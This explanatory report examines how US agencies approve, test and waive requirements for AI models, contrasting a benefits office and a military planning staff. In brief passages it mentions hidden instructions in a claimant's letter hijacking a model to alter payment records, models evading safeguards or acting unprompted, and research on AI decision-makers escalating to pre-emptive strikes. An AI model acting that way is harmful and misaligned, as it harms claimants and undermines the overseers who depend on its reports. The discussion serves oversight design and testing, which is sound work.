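None of these approvals covers what the model writes. The legal presumption applies to an assessment of "security controls and materials". DISA's three categories of security weakness all concern loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a wrong date in a benefits letter would not count. FedRAMP's five criteria for AI services don't mention accuracy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

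The limit makes sense, because hosting security is the only result in the first table that can remain largely valid when the model changes. OpenAI announced in April that GPT-5.5 was available in its government environment, and it makes newer models available there too. Evidence about OpenAI's access controls can still apply after several model changes if the surrounding service stays much the same. But a benefits office would learn little about the next model from its accuracy test of GPT-5.5.

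Hosting assessments have some bearing on behaviour, since access controls limit the damage a model can do. If an attacker hijacks the benefits office's model through a claimant's letter, the model can read or alter only the records it has access to. The assessments can also show that a service depends on someone else's AI. Since November, the FedRAMP Marketplace has listed the outside resources within each service's assessed scope, separating certified from uncertified ones and showing how the service uses them. An agency buying case-management software could use this list to check whose model processes its files, but it would still have to find out how well the model does so.

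### Attempts to share results about behaviour

The March 2026 memorandum between CAISI and GSA is the main civilian attempt to apply the same thinking to models. It supports USAi, GSA's trial platform, which agencies can use free of charge. Pritam Bordoloi (2026) reports in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using it by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

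GSA and CAISI plan to share testing methods more than results. GSA expects the partnership to help agencies avoid duplicating work, and CAISI is to help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the planned resources also include tools for measuring performance after deployment "in line with their distinct missions and operations". Neither announcement mentions a common store of results or calls for one agency to accept another's findings. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft similarly offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

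Shared methods still help agencies reuse results, because results from different methods are hard to compare. USAi could also keep several relevant conditions the same across agencies. If two agencies use the same model through it with the same filters, one agency's findings about refusals should apply to the other. The agencies' data and permissions would still differ, so findings about accuracy and behaviour with tools would need more caution. GSA could make reuse much easier by recording the exact version and settings used in every test on the platform.

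NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, announced in July 2026 and run by a different NIST division from CAISI, does share results. A data provider submits a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and developers volunteer models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes the scores. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). An agency can be a data provider, so in principle the benefits office could submit scanned forms and learn how well several models read them.

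The programme launched with results from one model, and in its first phase it will accept only a very limited number of further tests and models. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans for hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas eventually, along with enough security for controlled unclassified information. Until that security exists, the benefits office would have to use invented or thoroughly anonymised forms. The public leaderboard will give each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. The road map doesn't list the model's version, instructions or safeguards among the published details, and without that information another agency can't tell whether a score applies to the product it uses.

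The model exchanges that NSPM-11 ordered could let security agencies reuse each other's capability results if they receive identical weights. But access to the same model doesn't oblige agencies to share their findings, and NSPM-11 ended the 2024 requirement to send test results to CAISI. The exchanges also leave out civilian buyers such as the benefits office.

### Barriers to sharing

Classification is the most obvious barrier. Some results can reach several agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, but few staff in a benefits office have the clearance to see classified ones. Officials could keep the test questions secret and release only the conclusion, for example that a model gives little help with nuclear weapons. To let others reuse that conclusion safely, officials would also need to release the model's version, the state of its safeguards, the tools it had and the date of the test.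 These details seem much less sensitive than the questions, although even the version of an unreleased model might be secret.

Developers' confidentiality terms can prevent agencies from sharing results even when nothing is classified. Executive Order 14409's confidentiality requirements cover the government's early access to covered models. Developers also have good reason to keep competitors and attackers from learning what a model will do without its safeguards. But some secrecy is compatible with sharing inside government. OpenAI already gives agencies its security evidence through a controlled portal, and a developer could do the same with test results. GSA, which buys for many agencies at once, could ask for this in its contracts.

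An agency may also want to keep its data secret from a developer. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI began work in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If those methods work, an agency could test a model on sensitive records without handing them over. The methods alone wouldn't make the result useful to a second agency with different records.

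One agency's results may not apply to another agency's version of the same product, and this is easy to miss because the versions often share a name. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes a government service with fewer features than the commercial one. The web version of the government service searches stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. An evaluator who tested commercial ChatGPT with live search might find it reliable on current benefit rates, while the government version could give last month's rate from an old page. OpenAI advises users to check the source separately when they need current information.

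Some restrictions in the government service make results easier to reuse. Its command-line coding tool requires one exact software version and an unmodified settings file, so two agencies that follow the instructions have nearly the same set-up. The model itself is harder to keep constant. OpenAI offers snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model, but no legacy models, so a version that several agencies have tested will presumably disappear from the service at some point. Those agencies will then have to repeat at least their accuracy tests, or rely on whichever agency repeats them first.

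Test questions also become less useful as agencies share them, because someone may eventually post them online, where developers collect training data. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can answer 60% of them. If 50 questions leak and the model memorises their answers, it will get those 50 right plus 60% of the other 150, for a score of 70%. An agency can't tell from the new score whether the model has improved or memorised answers. OpenAI promises not to train its models on customers' data in the government service, which makes a leak through ordinary testing there less likely, but the promise doesn't cover copies that leak elsewhere.

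In its Technology Evaluation, NIST keeps the data in one place, runs every model there and circulates only the scores. This protects the questions, but an agency that takes over a score can't check whether they resemble its own work. A few retired or specially written sample questions would at least show the benefits office whether "reads official forms" meant clean typed pages or the creased, handwritten ones it gets in the post.

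## What must each agency still test for itself?

The benefits office has to test for itself whether a model reads its claimants' letters correctly. US civilian agencies have a public list of minimum practices for this work. Security agencies' AI systems must meet four criteria, but it's unclear whether officials have finished the standard methods for testing them.

### The civilian minimum

The civilian list comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to follow seven practices for high-impact AI. NSPM-11 still cited the memorandum in June 2026 as a model for the rules on national security systems.

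A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to important services. It can still be high-impact if a human makes the final decision. Agencies must presume that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including one that covers deciding who gets benefits, detecting fraud and setting penalties. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency normally publishes a summary.

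Whether a use is high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". If the benefits office uses the model to summarise appeals, it could argue that an officer decides each appeal from the file and uses the summary only as an aid. The memorandum does allow AI to play a part in a benefits decision without being high-impact. But if an officer has 20 appeals to decide by evening and reads only the summaries, the summaries are the basis for the decisions. The office could check by logging how often officers open the original file.

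For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks,
- complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically,
- monitor the AI in use for poor performance and harmful effects,
- train the people who operate it,
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable,
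- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

The impact assessment compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. It also covers data quality, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment before an official signs it.

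Few agencies can inspect a commercial model's weights, so Vought's memorandum lets them query the service and study its outputs, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. In his advice on purchasing, Vought tells agencies to make sure that vendors don't train models on the test data, so an office that shares its data should keep a second set that the vendor never sees.

The memorandum sets no pass mark. Agencies must plan to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't perform "at an appropriate level", and each agency decides what that level is. Two agencies could measure the same error rate in the same product and reach opposite decisions. This is reasonable if an error delays one agency's clients by an afternoon but leaves the other's without money for rent. However, it also lets an agency choose its standard after seeing the test results.

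Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should follow the seven practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum scale or duration, so an agency could perhaps call a six-month trial on 5,000 claimants a pilot, although a wrong decision would harm those claimants as much as any others.

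Agencies had until early April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. They must stop using noncompliant high-impact AI unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver. They must also reassess a system after a significant modification, which includes any update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A new model version or a looser filter could easily qualify, but the benefits office can only reassess changes it knows about.

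M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is a component of a national security system, so it doesn't apply to the planning staff's tool. It applies to the Department of War's other systems. If the department used the same model to rank civilian employees for promotion, it would have to follow the seven practices. The memorandum encourages intelligence agencies to follow the practices but doesn't require them to do so for any of their systems.

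### Four criteria for security agencies

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires that all AI in the national security enterprise be designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The table restates its definition of each term in plainer words and adds a question the planning staff might ask.

| Criterion | Definition | Possible question for the planning staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Does it produce workable options every time it gets complete and accurate reports? |
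| Robust | It maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions | Are the options still workable if a third of the reports are late or false? |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives | Does every option obey the commander's order to stay south of the river? |
| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it as needed | Can officers see which reports an option relied on, and stop the system? |

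The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this standard "precise". The definitions are clear, but they leave most decisions about measurement to whoever writes the test. A system only has to be reliable "under given conditions", so an agency that tests under easy conditions will find its system reliable. Steerability is harder to test than its definition implies, because evaluators mostly see a model's outputs and have to infer its internal behaviour from them.

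The memorandum separately requires "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. The list omits robustness, steerability and controllability, but agencies could hardly show that a system had these qualities without testing it.

The security rules are stricter than the civilian ones about companies changing their systems. Security agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The planning staff would then know when its old test results no longer apply. M-25-21 only recommends that civilian agencies consider contract terms on monitoring and evaluating performance.

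NSPM-11 says much less than M-25-21 about the people a system affects. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. That is somewhat harsh, since the memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law. But it doesn't require an impact assessment or give anyone a way to appeal. An appeal would make little sense for a brigade's route, but much more for a person whom an intelligence agency's model had wrongly flagged as a threat.

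### Have the detailed rules appeared?

A separate governance policy could fill some of these gaps. The Committee on National Security Systems and OMB's director had until about 3 September to issue the policy, which was supposed to match M-25-21 as far as appropriate. It is unclear whether they issued it.

The same is true of the standard TEVV methods, which were due about 3 October to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who review them before any publication. NSPM-11 calls for publication only "where appropriate", so the methods could be finished and in use without the public having seen them. The methods should also cover how to maintain high-security AI systems and verify that those systems meet requirements. Another provision calls for a plan that should include a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

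Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was also due for an update by about 3 September. No revised version seems to be public as of early December, so the latest available text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems and aims to make failures rarer and less harmful. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the directive's definitions need an update because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

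A week after NSPM-11 ordered the revision, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a rapid update could pose to troops and allies. He asked how the department would offset any change that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. His concern is understandable, because Hegseth had said in January that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

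The planning staff's tool drafts options for people to read and controls no weapon, so the directive presumably doesn't apply to it. But such tools may come to play a more direct part in decisions to fire. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a targeting doctrine approved in April describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, because the official was describing current practice. If the planning tool later sent its chosen option straight to armed drones, the staff would need to check again whether the directive applied.

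The best public evidence of how the Pentagon tests its own AI comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In October it reported on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the answers from one official on each project:

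- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements didn't align with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Most teams had also taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which are non-binding guidance. Still, an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system has no monitoring plan to follow. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. It accepted GAO's recommendations, including one on staffing, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

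The department's rules for software are more exact. Since 8 September, developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified and review it about as rigorously as human-written code. A human must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams must also record which models and versions they used. The planning staff would benefit from keeping the same records, because it can't trace a bad option to a faulty update without knowing which version produced the option.

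### What Congress has added

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act concerns the security of AI systems more than the quality of their answers. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that the section requires the Pentagon to create a framework for protecting the AI it acquires, including weights, source code and training data. The framework must address poisoned training data, deliberate tampering and accidental exposure of data, with strict requirements for highly capable systems. Contractors would have to comply with it under the defence purchasing rules and an existing cybersecurity certification scheme.

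The section requires a status report to Congress by 16 June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework itself. The existing certification scheme began with the fiscal 2020 act and took until autumn 2025 to finalise, so contractors may wait years for the AI version.

The act also provides for a Pentagon team to assess AI models, and the team could examine the models' behaviour as well as their security. Congress has separately required the department to have an AI steering committee. LawAI, a legal research group, worries that the committee's busy senior members will delegate the work to people with less authority, who might write the required report but put off resolving the harder policy disagreements. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Hegseth for a briefing on the plans within 60 days.

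Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have since proposed a bill about frontier models that the Pentagon already uses. It would apply to companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report, among other things, who has access to the weights, how models have evaded safeguards and what models have done without being prompted (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour.

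The planning staff could learn from such reports about problems that its own tests would never find, like a model evading its safeguards in another customer's system. But the companies would be reporting on themselves, and the seven days start only when a company discovers that a problem is material. And the reports would go to the Pentagon, even when a benefits office uses the same model.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and military AI, stop them and take manual control. The draft would also set criteria for testing, create a repository for failures and near misses, and ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems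 work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so it might have to do more testing with far fewer people.

Other provisions in the two chambers' bills would help with ordinary evaluation. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists one that would standardise the Pentagon's paperwork for managing security risk and another that would stop contractors from training commercial models on government data. The training ban should also help keep test cases out of future models.

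The fiscal 2027 defence bill was still not law in early December, and it was unclear which of its AI provisions would survive. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before because of the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Staff began merging the two bills in September. In mid-November, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) still considered enactment likely, though probably only after negotiators removed or changed some partisan House provisions. The Senate majority leader took the first procedural step on 3 December towards a larger bill that might include the defence act (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*).

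### One model, two tests

Suppose the benefits office and the planning staff now test the same version of a model. The office wants the model to summarize appeals for the officers who decide them, and the staff wants it to suggest options for moving a brigade. The invented figures below illustrate how different the two tests have to be.

| | Benefits appeals | Military options |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Closed appeals in which specialists have marked every fact that could change the decision | Past exercises and invented scenarios, some with missing or false reports |
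| Failure that matters | The summary omits or misstates a decisive fact | The staff accepts an option that can't work or needlessly escalates a conflict |
| Error measure | Share of summaries with such an error, for each group of claimants | Share of scenarios in which a bad option gets past the staff |
| Fallback | The officer reads the whole file | The staff plans without the model |

The benefits office tests the model on 400 closed appeals. It has specialists mark the decisive facts in each one because the original decisions may have been wrong. Of the 400 claimants, 300 have ordinary histories and 100 have unusual ones, such as several employers or medical records in another language. The model gets a decisive fact wrong in three of the ordinary cases and nine of the unusual ones.

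The overall error rate is 3%, but it is 1% for ordinary claimants and 9% for unusual ones. If the office handles 20,000 appeals a year with the same mix, about 600 summaries will contain a serious error. The office then needs to know how many of these errors its officers would catch. It can slip faulty summaries into a trial and count how many the officers notice. If they notice half, about 300 faulty summaries a year will still be used in decisions.

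The planning staff can't mark its test this way, because a brigade can move in several good ways and experienced planners may disagree about the best one. The staff can check each of the model's options against fixed limits, such as the weight a bridge can carry. It can also mix the model's options with human ones and ask planners to rate them without knowing which are which.

Checking fixed limits won't reveal a model that favours aggressive options, because an aggressive option can be feasible. Vincent mentions research suggesting that AI models acting as military decision-makers tend to escalate rapidly and strike pre-emptively under time pressure. The staff should therefore run some scenarios with a deadline and compare how often the model and the human planners choose force.

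Exercises are expensive, so the staff may manage only 40 scenarios. Even if no bad option gets through, the true failure rate could be fairly high. If the model and staff together fail in a share p of such scenarios, the chance of seeing no failures in 40 independent trials is (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 7.2%, so a perfect score can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 14 operations. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 scenarios without a failure.

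The benefits office's 97% result doesn't make up for the small number of exercises, because its test measures a different skill. A good summary of an appeal stays faithful to the file. But if the enemy plants a false report that a bridge is intact, a model that faithfully repeats its sources will send the brigade to a destroyed bridge. The staff needs a model that questions the report and fills gaps with sensible assumptions, whereas a model that fills gaps in an appeal might invent a plausible medical history.

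The consequences of errors also differ. The benefits office's errors mostly affect one claimant at a time, and the claimant may notice the mistake and ask for a human review. One bad assumption in a military plan can affect the whole brigade at once, possibly before anyone can correct it. A failure rate that the office could manage with a good appeals process might be unacceptable to the brigade's staff.

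One agency's bad score can still be useful to the other. If the benefits office finds that the model misreads dates in tables, the planning staff should check whether it also misreads dates in their delivery schedules.

Each agency should also test its fallback for when the model is unavailable. Officers at the benefits office can go back to reading whole files, but decisions will take longer, and a claimant whose payments have stopped may not be able to wait. The office should measure how many appeals it can handle without the model before it moves experienced staff to other work. The planning staff may have only minutes to switch to working without the model, and officers who have relied on it for a year may be out of practice. A good test would be to turn the model off without warning halfway through an exercise and see whether the staff can still finish the plan in time.

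## Who signs, and what does each signature cover?

Once the benefits office and the planning staff have finished their tests, someone in each organisation has to decide whether the results are good enough. Other officials will already have made decisions about the same model, mostly without knowing what either organisation wants it for.

### From release to use

The developer first decides to sell the model. If it let NSA run the classified benchmark beforehand, the NSA director may already have designated the model a covered frontier model. FedRAMP certifies the cloud service that hosts the model, and each agency's authorizing official accepts the security risk of the agency's own system. For a high-impact civilian use, an official must also accept the risk of using AI for that purpose, and the chief AI officer can waive some requirements. A commander or agency head is responsible for how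 people then use the system.

| Signer | Legal basis | What the decision covers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own choice; Executive Order 14409 authorises no licence | Sale of the model with the developer's chosen safeguards | Fitness for any agency's work |
| NSA director | Executive Order 14409 | Whether cyber capability exceeds a classified threshold | Accuracy, other dangers, permission to sell or use the model |
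| FedRAMP, or DISA for sensitive military data | 2022 statute; DISA's security guide | Security of a cloud service | What the model writes |
| Authorizing official | OMB Circular A-130; separate rules for national security systems | Security and privacy risk of one information system | Usually, the quality of the model's answers |
| Official accepting the AI risk | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | One high-impact use in one agency | Authorization of the information system; national security systems |
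| Chief AI officer | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Waivers, pilots and disputed high-impact classifications | Routine approval of each use; national security systems |
| Commander or agency head | Existing authority; NSPM-11 for national security uses | Lawful use by the people under them | Technical soundness of the model |

None of these people certifies that a model is safe for all government uses, and no public US rule seems to give anyone else that job. NSA's designation is closer to a warning than an approval. FedRAMP certification applies most widely but covers only hosting. If a salesperson tells the benefits office that a model is "government-approved", the office should ask who approved it and what the approval covers.

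### The authorizing official's position

NIST, following OMB's rules, defines an authorizing official as a senior official or executive who can take responsibility for running an information system at an acceptable level of risk. At CMS, which runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the chief information officer does this job.

In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the evidence package contains an executive summary, a security and privacy plan, assessors' reports, and a plan of action with milestones for dealing with known weaknesses. The official weighs the risk and grants or refuses authorization.

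Suppose the assessors of the benefits office's system find that the encryption works but that former employees' accounts stay open for a week after they leave. The official might approve the system on condition that the office fixes this within a month. "Accepting the risk" means judging that the remaining danger is tolerable and taking responsibility for that judgement. The claimants, who would suffer most from stolen records, have no part in the decision.

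It is less clear whether the official can judge how the model behaves. The role's definition covers risks to the agency's mission and reputation and to individuals, and a model that invents medical histories endangers all of these. But NIST defines "impact" for security as the effect of losing confidentiality, integrity or availability, and for privacy as the harm people could suffer when a system processes their personal information. A false summary of a claimant's file arguably fits the privacy definition, so the official would have some grounds to ask for accuracy figures.

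The standard package doesn't require such figures, however. Assessors check whether security and privacy controls are in place and working as intended, so in most cases the official probably sees the controls and little of the model's behaviour. Someone used to judging access logs may also struggle to decide whether a 9% error rate for claimants with unusual histories is tolerable. Attaching the AI impact assessment to the package would at least let the official see the figure.

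A commercial model also resembles what NIST calls a commodity service, which a provider sells to many customers. The buyer sees little of how the provider manages the service and usually can't insist on particular controls. An official who relies on another organisation's package grants an "authorization to use", and must still explicitly accept the risk for their own agency.

Federal auditors have found problems that make the authorizing official's job harder. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges agencies to collect and apply lessons from earlier purchases, which would help officials learn from other agencies' mistakes. GAO also found that OMB's government-wide AI guidance did not fully address privacy risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls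 on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. That gap matters because privacy is the part of the official's job closest to the model's behaviour.

The planning staff's authorizing official works under different security rules. The Committee on National Security Systems sets the baseline requirements. A June 2026 memorandum re-established the committee and rescinded the 1990 directive that had governed it. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* reports that the NSA director can issue emergency directives to agencies when serious threats emerge. The director can therefore intervene after an authorizing official has approved a system, but this power does not include approving models.

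### Accepting the risk of a high-impact use

OMB keeps this decision separate from the security authorization. Its memorandum M-25-21 requires "the individual accepting the risk" to sign the impact assessment for a high-impact use. Agencies must place the power to accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and OMB encourages them to choose officials accountable for the work's results. In the benefits office, that could be the head of appeals. The signer receives the independent reviewer's comments, but the memorandum doesn't oblige the signer to follow them.

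The chief AI officer sets up the agency's review process, tracks high-impact uses, certifies pilots, and can overrule a colleague's decision that a use isn't high-impact. The officer doesn't have to approve every high-impact use, but some agencies give the officer more to do. The Department of Labor's *DOL 2025 AI Compliance Plan* (2025) has the chief AI officer's staff review each use and audit it according to its risk. An agency may appoint its chief information officer as chief AI officer, so one person could hold two of the positions in the table.

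Much depends on whether an agency classifies a use as high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services classified only two of its nearly 450 listed uses as high-impact, and FedScoop could not tell from the published information whether the department had misclassified any. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The two departments do different work, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

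The public record shows little about what the signers saw. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks agencies one question about an authorization to operate and, for deployed high-impact uses, separate questions about testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, so the benefits office could report that it had tested the model without giving an error rate. Even these simple answers can be informative. NASA told FedScoop in April that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete.

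### How waivers begin and end

A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific application or component. The officer must first assess that system and its context, and determine in writing that following the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. After a flood, for example, the benefits office might argue that an independent review would delay emergency payments by six weeks.

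The chief AI officer can't delegate the decision to waive a requirement and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and evidence. The waiver doesn't need OMB's approval. The agency publishes a summary, and if the use is too sensitive to list, the agency must still publish how many requirements it has waived. The Department of War has to report waivers too, although it is exempt from the inventory.

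The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly. The officer can also revoke the waiver at any time, and the agency must then follow the waived practice or safely stop using the AI. The memorandum sets no maximum duration, so an officer could renew a waiver indefinitely.

Agencies have hardly used this power. In April, FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. The department had waived the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that finds lessons in old documents. It had also classified the tool as not high-impact, so it presumably didn't need a waiver.

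Reclassifying a use is easier than waiving a requirement, because the agency doesn't have to certify the decision every year. Around the April deadline, the Environmental Protection Agency moved a records management system out of the high-impact category, and the Department of Energy moved two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. These decisions may well have been right, since an office assistant doesn't usually determine anyone's rights. But because agencies can reclassify a use instead of seeking a waiver, a low number of waivers is weak evidence that they are following the practices.

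The Department of War has a much looser kind of waiver for its own rules. Its January strategy (Department of War, 2026) listed authorizations to operate and "test and evaluation" among the areas where it wanted to remove "blockers". The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It doesn't require the board to give written reasons, set an end date or publish its decisions. Defence Secretary Hegseth said that barriers in these areas were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has a point, because soldiers can die waiting for a useful tool, but they can also die if a tool fails in a way that a skipped test would have revealed.

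The board can't waive what Congress requires. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the fiscal 2026 defence act contains binding requirements for AI security and for teams to assess AI. The board presumably can't waive OMB's minimum practices either, because OMB gives that power only to the chief AI officer.

National security systems have no clear public equivalent of the civilian waiver. The framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* listed high-impact uses and prohibited others, such as removing humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. The waivers in NSPM-11 concern contracts with excluded suppliers, not testing.

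### What commanders and agency heads answer for

Under NSPM-11, commanders, directors and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command. The obligations in that passage are to respect free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and to avoid ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* refers more broadly to clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command. Neither document creates a form for a commander to sign or lists the evidence they must see.

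A brigade commander who adopts one of the planning tool's options still signs the order to move, and answers for it as if human staff had drafted it. This rule is sensible because a commander who could blame the software would have less reason to question it. The commander can probably tell whether a route makes sense but may not know that the supplier replaced the model last week. The planning staff could mark each option with the model's version and the limits of its last test.

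M-25-21 lets agency heads delegate the acceptance of AI risk, so the head of a large department may not hear about a model its benefits office uses until the model fails. Even if an agency's director is accountable on paper, NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

### When the supplier changes the model

An update can leave some approvals in place and undermine others. The rules on notice vary as much as the approvals do.

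| Approval | Duty to tell the government about changes | Who decides whether to look again |
|---|---|---|
| NSA designation | None in the order | The developer, by offering the new version, and then NSA |
| FedRAMP certification | The provider reports on changes to the service | FedRAMP |
| Authorization to operate | The same reports, plus the agency's own monitoring | Authorizing official |
| Acceptance of AI risk | None for the supplier, unless the contract includes one | The agency, following its reassessment plan |
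| Waiver of a minimum practice | None for the supplier, unless the contract includes one | Chief AI officer |
| Use in a national security system | The government must know of and approve material changes | NSPM-11 names no official |

New weights could move a model above or below NSA's threshold, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify whether a designation carries over to a retrained version. The authorization to operate would probably remain valid, since most of the evidence about hosting would still hold. Older FedRAMP guidance, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *CA-6*, has the provider describe the types of change that would affect security risk and the authorizing official or a joint board approve those types, which might not include new weights.

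The acceptance of AI risk is more likely to need revisiting, because an agency must reassess a high-impact use after a significant modification. The benefits office needs new tests to be sure whether an update has made its old results misleading. It should rerun the same 400 closed appeals on every new version and return the assessment to the head of appeals if errors increase. The contract should also require notice of new versions.

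Changing a model's safeguards can cause problems even when its weights stay the same. A looser filter might let text in a claimant's letter hijack the model, while a stricter one might block files that mention strong painkillers and so delay the claims of people who take them. Either change could leave the hosting unaffected, so the authorizing official might never hear of it.

NSPM-11's rule against unapproved changes is the strictest, because a company must not even have the capability to make them. The supplier can't easily change the weights on its own if the planning staff runs them on the government's classified servers, but if the supplier runs the service, the staff has to rely mostly on the contract. The memorandum doesn't define "materially", so the two sides could disagree about whether a small filter change needs approval.

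The Department of War's January strategy calls for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. The planning staff would have to run ten exercises a day to complete, in that time, the 300 that could rule out a failure rate above 1%. But the strategy doesn't expressly order every unit to switch by day 30, so the staff could keep using the old version while it tests the new one, if its superiors and the supplier allow it.

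### One approver or several?

The best argument for a single approver is that officials who share approval can miss a risk. Suppose a claimant's letter contains hidden instructions that make the model change a payment record. Under OMB's memorandum, manipulation of a model is a risk of using AI, while an improper change to a record is a loss of integrity and so falls to the authorizing official. Each official could reasonably assume that the other had dealt with the problem.

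Two approvals can also be reasonable separately but bad in combination. The authorizing official might let the model edit records, believing that a human checks its work. The head of appeals might accept a 3% error rate, believing that the model only writes summaries and can't change anything. Both would be wrong about the system. A single approver with all the evidence would be more likely to notice, and it would be clear whom to blame. The Department of War uses "single accountable leaders" for its seven leading AI projects for much the same reason, although it judges them partly on speed, which encourages them to approve things quickly.

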